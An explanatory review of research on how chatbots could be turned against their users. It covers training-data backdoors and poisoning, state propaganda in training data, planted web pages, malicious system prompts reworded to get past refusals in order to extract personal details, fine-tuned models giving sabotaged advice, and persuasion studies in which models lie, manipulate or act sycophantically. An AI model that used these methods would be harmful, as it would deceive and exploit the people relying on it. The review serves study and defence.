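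The result is striking, but it falls well short of demonstrating the scenario. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they didn't test whether a stranger's web pages would get past a developer's collection and filtering. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that follows pre-training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly wore the backdoor away.

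Anyone who wants to mislead the public would also need a different kind of trigger, because nobody in the invented town types a secret phrase before asking about the clinic. A political backdoor would have to respond to an ordinary topic. On most topics, the poisoned pages would compete with many honest ones, a problem that doesn't arise with a made-up phrase. Poisoning 250 documents may be nowhere near enough to change what a model says about a president. It might have more effect on a subject that almost nobody has written about, such as the closure of one clinic in a small town, but the experiments so far don't settle this.

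### State media in the training data

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six connected studies on whether government control of newspapers affects chatbots. The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for Chinese state-coordinated news and found more than 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language total. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. In a typical dataset, such material was 41 times as common as text from Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*. Commercial models could also reproduce distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

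Next the team trained an open-weight model further on different kinds of Chinese text. The team's companion site, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, reports that with only 6,400 documents of state-scripted news, the further-trained model gave the more pro-government answer in about 80% of comparisons with the original. (A figure of 50% would mean no change.) Other state media had a smaller effect, and general Chinese web text had an even smaller one. The experiment shows that the text caused the change. The effect is probably smaller in a commercial model, which is trained on the same text mixed with everything else and then trained further.

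The commercial models leaned the same way, however. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, there was no meaningful difference. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in a country's own language when its press was less free. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current ones. On his site, solomonmg, he reports a very strong correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and pro-government answers.

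The comparison between countries can't establish a cause by itself. People who live under censorship may write more favourably about their government even outside the state press, and models would learn from that too. The researchers suspect that the tilt comes from ordinary training rather than a deliberate attempt to manipulate chatbots, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. "Launder" refers to how a chatbot's answer obscures a source that would be clear to someone reading a government newspaper. The researchers worry that governments will now see a reason to manipulate chatbots deliberately.

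Languages with little text online are the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda from the model's data and taking extra care with topics on which Russian law suppresses other views, because even ordinary Russian web pages on those topics mostly repeat the official position.

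Models built in China are a separate case because their providers answer to the state. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, which places these models on the purpose-built route. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, tested five of them on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. That figure does not separate answers that repeated a false claim from those that avoided the topic.

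### Pages planted for chatbots to find

Computer scientist Mark Riedl showed the effect of a planted page with a harmless test. He left a note on his own website asking Microsoft's search engine to call him a time travel expert, and Copilot did so, according to *When LLMs Learn to Lie* in Communications of the ACM. An industry called generative engine optimisation now uses honest and less honest versions of this idea to help clients' pages appear in chatbots' answers. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies in the industry and cites a market of about $1 billion in 2025.

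Miller and two colleagues at Demos, a British think tank, tested how chatbots respond to 50 hostile narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes the foundation as a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used the narratives without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

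The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that pose as local news outlets and mostly recycle Russian state media. Riddle suggests that Russia targets the text Western chatbots draw on because it has no leading AI model of its own and so no other way to influence them. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false narratives 33% of the time. It quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had concluded that influencing AI was probably the network's main purpose, according to Meduza's *Russian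 disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the finding in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claims. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those cited them in support of a false claim. All 34 were answers to narrow questions that mainstream media had hardly covered, and none were answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", topics on which good sources are scarce and a chatbot uses whatever it can find. They argued that successful manipulation would have produced Pravda citations on all kinds of questions.

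That argument is weaker than it looks, because thirteen prompts are very few and a propagandist has every reason to target topics nobody else is writing about. A false story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a data void, since honest reporters have no reason to cover something that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create such voids artificially. The evidence counts against the idea that Pravda has corrupted chatbots in general, but it fits rather well with the idea that planted pages influence answers on obscure subjects.

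In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, which studies disinformation, tested chatbots with questions built from claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claims in about 70% of their answers. Russian state-aligned sites reported, for instance, that Russian forces had captured the village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Mistral answered that Russia had taken it. Claude repeated the Russian ministry's statement but added that it had found no independent confirmation. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave four very different kinds of answer, including that there was no evidence for the claim.

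When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often as before, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement. The claims may have reached other pages by then.

### How the same chatbots score 5% and 70%

Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that earlier audits overstated the danger mainly because they were too small. Their system automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, then put each question to five leading models about three times, collecting nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions aligned with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.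 When models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a bad answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False narratives from the Pravda network | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, most of them on narrow claims | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| GDI | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | About 70% |
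| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Alignment with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The choice of questions can produce much of this spread. Imagine a chatbot that gives false answers to 40% of questions about obscure propaganda claims and to 1% of all other questions. An auditor who asks only about obscure claims will correctly report a rate of 40%, and one who asks equal numbers of both kinds will correctly report 20.5%. If one in every thousand questions from real users is about an obscure claim, they will get false answers about 1% of the time.

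Audit results also depend on how the questions are phrased. NewsGuard tests each claim with three invented users. One asks neutrally, one assumes that the claim is true, and one is a propagandist who wants help spreading it. A chatbot that writes a false article for the propagandist has failed, but it has not deceived anyone yet. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports the two kinds of result separately. On pro-Kremlin claims, Claude repeated the falsehood in 3 of 20 answers to the two ordinary users and in 2 of 10 answers to the propagandist.

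The choice of questions can't explain the whole difference, because Alyukov and colleagues also asked mostly narrow questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard, and still found a rate of only 5%. They accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. They also tested fewer chatbots than NewsGuard did. GDI's results show how much the counting rule can matter. Mistral and Claude each repeated claims about 70% of the time, but when they did, Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of cases and Claude in 28%. Counting only those cases lowers the rates to roughly 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude.

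Small samples make results noisy. Three bad answers out of 20 is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Marchl and colleagues present the 15% as a sign that Claude had become worse, which may be true, but one or two different answers would have changed that conclusion. Repeating a question many times doesn't help much, because it shows how consistent the chatbot is on that question but not how it would answer the thousands of questions that nobody asked. The main strength of Greene and Shapiro's 6,000 questions is that they cover more of that range.

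Results also vary by date and language. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the 11 chatbots it audited in January 2026 repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives, and the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) called the results surprisingly good. An audit in seven languages, summarised by SSRC, found failure rates from 34% in French to 55% in Russian, though it counted refusals to answer as failures.

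Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide for the average person with an average question about Ukraine, and it is reassuring, but less so when a bad actor can choose the subject. Suppose a rumour on social media sends 10,000 people to the imaginary chatbot to ask about one obscure claim. About 4,000 of them would get the false answer, however low the average across all questions. A dispute about a clinic in a town with one local newspaper is already close to a data void. The bad actor would still have to make people ask about it, and no audit measures how often real users ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish aggregated data on this.

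### Ease against reach

A hostile system prompt is technically the easiest method that gives real control. It requires no model training and little skill, works on every topic, and mostly got past the safeguards of commercial models in the health experiment. Publishing a web page is just as easy, but the result depends on what else has been written, which chatbot fetches the page and how that chatbot treats a doubtful source. Fine-tuning takes somewhat more effort and may make the chatbot less polite. The full process of poisoning a commercial model's pre-training remains unproven. For covert personas, getting a model to comply is the smallest difficulty, because a bad actor can run an open-weight one.

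Tainting a chatbot's sources can reach the most people, because it gives an outsider access to another company's users. State media probably have the widest influence of this kind at present, perhaps without anyone having planned it. However, this influence slants how a chatbot describes a government, which is very different from telling northerners one thing and southerners another. To do that to millions of people, a bad actor would need control of a chatbot that is already popular. Very few people have that control, but in May 2025 someone bypassed xAI's review and changed Grok's instructions.

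## Experiments on trust and disclosure

A bad actor who controls a chatbot still needs people to trust it. Researchers use the word "trust" for at least three things: a rating on a questionnaire, willingness to tell the chatbot personal details, and acting on its advice. These often go together, but someone may give an app a low rating and still follow its directions because they are in a hurry. In the scenario, people's disclosures help the bad actor decide what to tell them, but only their actions can lead to unrest. Ratings are probably the least informative of the three measures, although they are the easiest to collect.

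### Chatbots built to collect personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested whether people disclose personal information to chatbots built to extract it. They assumed an attacker with little technical skill who writes a hostile system prompt for a ready-made model and publishes the resulting chatbot where people will find it. OpenAI's GPT Store alone has more than 3 million custom chatbots. The models in the study refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal details, but complied once the system prompt was reworded.

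The researchers made 12 chatbots by combining three open-weight models (a small and a large Llama, and a small Mistral) with four strategies, and randomly assigned each of 502 people to one chatbot. Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot and talked about whatever they liked. They learned the study's real purpose only at the end. Software searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, and its results largely agreed with those of a researcher who checked 60 conversations by hand. Participants also rated their trust and the privacy risk on five-point scales, and reported whether they had given false details. The team checked some of these reports against participants' profiles on the recruitment site and confirmed that 40 people who admitted giving false details had done so.

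| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Personal details it collected | Trust rating | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted normally | Almost none | Baseline | 3 |
| Direct | Openly asked for details at every turn | The most, level with user-benefit | Below benign | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped with the request, then asked | The most, level with direct | Below benign | 17 |
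| Reciprocal | Also sympathised, told relatable stories and promised confidentiality | Fewer than direct, many more than benign | Same as benign | 4 |

The user-benefit strategy collected no more information than asking directly, although the team had predicted it would collect the most because people often trade privacy for something useful. One likely reason is that the direct chatbot, without being told to, also dealt with the user's request first in 54% of its conversations, which made the two strategies more similar than planned. Participants expressed discomfort in about 34% of conversations with the direct chatbots and 19% with the user-benefit ones. One complained of feeling "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although a few people found the chatbots' stories inauthentic.

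The paper calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective, although it collected less information than either of the other malicious strategies. That makes sense if the bad actor wants true details from unsuspecting people. But the paper doesn't count true details separately, so the direct chatbots may still have collected more of them. People told the direct chatbots the most but trusted them the least, so greater disclosure does not necessarily mean greater trust.

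This trial is widely reported as showing that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times" more personal information. That figure appears in a King's College London press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), which doesn't explain the calculation, but not in the paper. The trial supports the claim that malicious chatbots collect far more, but not a particular multiple, because the benign chatbots collected so little that a small change in their figure would greatly change the ratio. For example, if the benign chatbots had collected 0.8 details per person and a malicious one 10, the ratio would be 12.5. If the benign figure had been 0.4, the ratio would be 25, although the malicious chatbot would have been no more effective.

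Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new participants an ordinary form that promised a more personalised chat in return for their details. Only 24% filled in any of it, whereas 93% of the people who talked to one malicious chatbot and 97.5% of those who talked to another disclosed something. The comparison is a little unfair because the form had a button for continuing without it. But a conversation has no such button, and people may find it awkward to ignore a question from a chatbot that has just helped them.

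People mostly disclosed fairly mild details, such as their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health conditions and income less often. The larger Llama collected more than either of the small models, and people felt that it asked for too much, but they trusted it no less. Each participant took part in one paid session for a university study, and some may have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the university. The trial also didn't test whether the details would have helped anyone to persuade the people who gave them.

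### Following a sabotaged chatbot

*"I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do"* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), titled after a participant's remark, is an experiment on acting on a chatbot's advice. The researchers asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a simulated work laptop with a chatbot's help. The five tasks covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. An honest model helped participants with the first three tasks they did. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had fine-tuned to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Participants believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was, and they could not check its answers online.

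Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. That suggests people followed bad advice in at least 20 of the 30 sabotaged tasks, but the paper elsewhere reports 16. Unfinished tasks may explain the difference.

People noticed bad advice mainly when they could picture what might go wrong. Five of the six who rated the sabotaged advice on screen locks distrusted it, since it is easy to imagine a stranger using an unlocked laptop. Four of the six who rated the antivirus advice trusted it. It told them to run two antivirus programs at once, which is a mistake but sounds like extra protection. One person who objected had previously learned to run only one. Even on the familiar topic of passwords, several people made weak ones, perhaps because the chatbot had told them that long passwords were out of date. Nobody reported suspecting that the chatbot had been switched. Those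 who noticed a problem thought the advice was poor, and some of them still called the chatbot helpful.

Some participants followed the advice even though they distrusted it. One had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but carried them out, having no experience of firewalls and no second source to turn to. A survey would have recorded this person as a sceptic, but their scepticism did not change what they did.

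Trust also depended on whether the chatbot gave correct directions to a setting. One participant refused to disable the screen lock but still raised the chatbot's rating from two to three, apparently because it had led them to the right menu. The app in the invented town would also benefit from people mistaking accuracy for trustworthiness, since it had given correct bus times for a year.

The compliance rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary life. The written instructions told participants to complete each task "based on the advice" of the chatbot, and they risked nothing by setting a weak password on a practice laptop. The study also had no comparison group, and 15 people are too few for a reliable percentage. The reasons people gave for noticing or not noticing are more useful than the count.

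### Does sounding warm help?

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that a friendly manner could hinder a malicious chatbot. The study's 407 participants read about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis. The assistant's explanations were also either plain or based on the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

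The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal explanations made the assistant less persuasive. Adding both made it more persuasive than adding only one, but not more than the plain version. The assistant's style had no detectable effect on people's decisions. With all four assistants, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

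Participants deferred to the chatbot to a striking degree, but the experiment can't show how much of this its arguments caused. Nobody reconsidered the budget without a chatbot, and the chatbot ended its answers by encouraging people to re-evaluate it. The flood barrier was also fictional, so participants had no earlier opinion of it, whereas people in the northern district would have strong opinions about their clinic. The result on warmth may be just as specific to this set-up, because the chatbot's friendliness was little more than "Great question" and an emoji, which may have seemed insincere.

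Higher trust ratings were associated with more persuasion and more reliance on the assistant. But people who thought they knew a lot about AI relied on the assistant more, even though they rated its competence lower. Confidence in one's own knowledge of AI may therefore offer little protection.

Instructing a model to sound warm is different from training it to be warm. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others which found that such training can make a model less accurate and more sycophantic. A chatbot that agrees with everyone is badly suited to changing minds, which could hinder a bad actor, but it would be much better at making angry people more certain that they are right.

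### Four weeks of conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials that followed people over time. In it, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". When set to be more relationship-seeking, it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of relationship-seeking, a type of topic (emotional matters or UK policy) and a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session.

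The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones, averaged over the month. All the answers are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 pp |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 pp |
| Wanting to consult it between sessions, or using its advice | +2.7 pp |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 pp |
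| Finding it helpful | No clear difference |

These effects are modest, and all were measured by ratings. People can feel comfortable about sharing personal thoughts without doing so, whereas Zhan and colleagues counted what people actually shared.

Trust developed unevenly over time, with people becoming more attached to the chatbots but enjoying them less. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less understood each week. Relationship-seeking versions were at first 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed.

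Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, about twice the rate among people who had used it once. That comparison is weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to the one-session or four-week study. A month of relationship-seeking conversation had no detectable effect on mental health or loneliness.

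Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, and the maximum setting of 1 put people off. The typical commercial model released in 2025 already scored about 0.3, so a bad actor would not have to change a model's manner much. The model's memory mostly made no difference, which counts somewhat against the theory that chatbots become powerful by accumulating personal details. But the model used its memory to make conversation, not to choose arguments, so the trial did not test the most important part of the theory, that personal details help a chatbot choose more persuasive arguments. In separate automated tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at a very cold setting to 89% at a very warm one, both more extreme than any setting used with participants.

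MIT and OpenAI also ran a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of topic. People who used it for longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Those who rated it as more trustworthy were also more dependent. But neither time spent nor trust was randomly assigned, so dependence may have led people to use and trust it more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, far less than a devoted user of a companion app might.

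Together, the two trials don't support a general rule that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it. In the British trial, people who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy. In the ChatGPT trial, people given personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything, by 0.06 on a five-point scale. Both results could be right, because the trials used different comparison groups and asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues counted using the AI's advice as reliance, while Fang and colleagues asked about distress and a feeling of needing the chatbot.

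Attachment to one chatbot may make people more willing to accept another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) reports that people's views of their existing AI companion strongly predicted their views of a new, generic chatbot, and that these views became more alike from the third week of a month-long study. People who trust their companion might therefore trust a new app without good reason. The correlation could also arise because some people like chatbots in general.

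People react differently to discovering a chatbot's hidden purpose. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion chatbot called Day, which had a goal for each conversation that users didn't know about. When the researchers revealed the goals in interviews, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. These goals concerned how to steer a conversation, so people might well react more strongly to a political aim.

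### Does a bond make people easier to persuade?

The scenario assumes that people who are attached to a chatbot will believe things from it that they would otherwise doubt. None of these experiments shows this. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In this week-long study, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they thought were human, but one was an AI, as on the covert-persona route. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, against 18% for the human (roughly ten people against four). This suggests that an AI can be better than a human at winning trust and compliance. But both partners had the same week to form a bond, so the study doesn't show how many people would have complied with either one on the first day.

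Criminals evidently believe that emotional bonds make victims more likely to pay. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which scammers spend weeks or months building intimacy before asking for money. In one operation they examined, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and gaining trust. But these workers also drop unpromising targets, so the people who eventually pay may have been the easiest to persuade from the start.

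Even brief rapport may make an AI more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), participants talked with an AI that argued for a position and a second AI that listened. Their attitudes changed most when the second AI let itself be persuaded and there had also been an icebreaker session. However, an icebreaker is much shorter than a year of daily use, and some of the effect came from the second AI's apparent agreement.

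A proper test would randomly assign people to a month with either a relationship-seeking chatbot or a cold one, then have the chatbot argue for something they doubt. Kirk and colleagues came close to this. About half of their participants debated UK policies with the model, which always argued in favour, and rated their support before and after each conversation. The main results do not include whether the relationship-seeking versions changed more minds, but the ratings could be used to find out. If the shifts in support grew between the first week and the fourth with those versions but not with the cold ones, that would be good evidence that the bond itself makes people easier to persuade.

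## Experiments on belief: how far a chatbot told to mislead can move people

In most experiments on persuasion, the chatbot argues its case without first forming a bond with the person, usually in a single conversation of about ten minutes. These experiments test only one step in the process, whether beliefs change. But the evidence on that step is unusually good, because more than 100,000 people have taken part in the largest of these randomized studies.

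### Arguing for a conspiracy theory and against it

In 2026 researchers reported four experiments in which chatbots tried to make 3,996 Americans believe or disbelieve a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind President Kennedy's assassination. A language model checked that the description expressed uncertainty and condensed it into a short statement. Participants rated the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who answered between 25 and 75 stayed in the study. They then exchanged up to ten messages with a chatbot instructed in its system prompt to argue for or against the theory.

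The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that other researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing requests and that was told it could lie and invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points among people whose chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among those whose chatbot argued against it. The standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, produced much the same result. A bad actor building a chatbot to mislead people would therefore have needed only a system prompt, not fine-tuning.

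On average, the honest chatbot moved people no further than the misleading one, although it should have if vigilance mostly works. Very large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory, which is some evidence for vigilance. A typical participant who started at 50 and heard the case for a conspiracy theory ended up at about 64, leaning towards the theory but not believing it.

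Studying undecided people probably made the effect look larger than it would be among the general public. Someone who is sure that the moon landings happened already knows good reasons to believe it, and the study doesn't show how far a chatbot could move such a person. But most people are undecided about a rumour they have only just heard. Few northerners in the invented town would have had a firm opinion on whether southerners had lobbied against their clinic, so the participants may fairly represent the people who would hear that sort of claim. Participants' prior trust in AI made no consistent difference to the results, which suggests that a chatbot with good arguments needs less trust than the scenario assumes.

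Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy read a notice that the AI might have misled them. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief typically ended up lower than at the start. So the damage is reversible, at least when the correction comes within minutes and draws on a full record of what the person heard. Someone who has used a malicious app at home is unlikely to get a correction that meets either condition.

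### Misleading people with true statements

In another experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The chatbot that argued against conspiracies worked as well as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points. The one that argued for them raised belief by only 4.8 points, about a third of the original effect.

Part of this drop came from the chatbot changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't properly do so. Often it opened with the case for the theory and then, as it brought in accurate facts, ended up arguing against it. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Without them, the average rise works out at about 8 points, which is still more than half of what the lying chatbot achieved. (The researchers report a larger reduction than this for the remaining conversations, which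 is hard to square with their averages.)

A truthful chatbot can still mislead by leaving something out, which psychologists call paltering. On the Kennedy assassination, it could truthfully say that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy. It could omit that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a panel of the National Academy of Sciences rejected that evidence in 1982. Even in the experiments that allowed lying, most of what chatbots promoting conspiracy theories told people was accurate. An automated fact-checker gave their claims an average of about 70 out of 100 in the first experiment, against 79 for chatbots arguing against the theories. In the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment and by 8.2 when the chatbots were told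 to say only true things.

The truth-only instruction is easy to add and it helps, but whoever writes the system prompt can leave it out. To restrain a malicious deployer, a developer would have to train the model to behave this way without the instruction. That training would still do little against tainted sources, where a chatbot repeats a planted claim because nothing in its sources contradicts it.

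Some developers seem to have trained their models to refuse. When the researchers tested newer models, GPT-5.2 almost never agreed to promote a conspiracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied. Companies have released newer models since, so these results are a poor guide to which products are safe now. They do show that refusal is technically feasible and that more capable models don't necessarily refuse.

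Participants also wrote mock social media posts about their theory. The chatbots that argued against conspiracies made these posts considerably more accurate, but those that argued for conspiracies hardly changed them. People who talked to the latter became more inclined to believe their theory but no more inclined to say so in public, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. If that holds outside the laboratory, a malicious chatbot would have to reach most of its believers directly, because the people it convinced would do little to spread its claims.

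### Rumours in the first week after a shooting

Debunking a fifty-year-old conspiracy theory is comparatively easy for a chatbot because other people have already collected the evidence. Unrest is more likely to follow a rumour about something that happened this week. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested honest chatbots soon after two events. The first test took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second took place 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about the event in question.

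Talking to a chatbot that argued against the theory lowered belief by about 7 points compared with talking to one about something else. It also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk one. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot argued less from evidence than it does about older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked what would change the person's mind and recommended reliable sources.

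The effect is about half the size of the effect in the experiments with undecided people, but these participants already leaned towards a conspiracy theory and so were probably harder to persuade. Later surveys gave mixed results. Two months after the first shooting, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no such benefit for beliefs about an attack on a church, although general belief in conspiracy theories was slightly lower.

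This is somewhat reassuring in the case of the invented town, because a rival chatbot could apparently calm a rumour before reporters had established the facts, if residents consulted it.

### Manipulative tactics and whether they work

In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot chose its own tactics. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested whether a chatbot that manipulates more also persuades more. They ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and nutritional supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India.

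One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal (such as winning support for a policy) and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. Another group talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but its instructions left out the tactics and forbade deception. The control group read cards that argued for one side. In India, for example, one card for paying farm subsidies directly to farmers described how middlemen divert cheap fertiliser to factories.

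Another language model then searched the replies on public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and maligning a group of people. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. A deployer can therefore get manipulative replies without asking for them. On public policy, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two chatbots, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often.

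One reason may be that the two groups' experiences differed less than those percentages suggest. Each conversation had at least five replies. If manipulative replies were scattered at random, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the first group and 37% in the second would contain at least one. They probably cluster, but many people in the second group must have met some manipulation too, and everybody in both groups met a persistent, one-sided argument. If the ordinary argument accounts for most of the persuasion, adding threats and guilt won't change much.

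Some tactics may also put people off. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its position, while people whose chatbot maligned others or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the three most common tactics, so chatbots told to manipulate often used tactics that seem not to work. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, because a chatbot may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting. The result about maligning deserves more attention than it has had, because the scenario requires setting groups against each other and maligning was one of the tactics associated with success.

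Akbulut and colleagues also used a rather coarse measure of success. They counted a "flip" when someone crossed the middle of a 0–100 scale towards the chatbot's side, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but one from 5 to 45 does not. Two chatbots could therefore score the same number of flips even if one moved people much further.

Results differed by subject. On investments, the chatbot told to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs more often than the one given only a hidden goal. On supplements, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, perhaps because Gemini's safety training made it dull on health. Participants did find it repetitive on that subject. India differed from Britain and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

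### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Something else must explain why chatbots change minds, since manipulation explains so little. The largest study of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The models typically moved people's agreement by 7 to 12 points on a 0–100 scale. The researchers varied several factors to see which increased the effect.

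| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message written by it | +2.9 pp |
| The same comparison with GPT-4.5 | +3.6 pp |
| A model pre-trained with ten times as much computing power | +1.6 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 pp |
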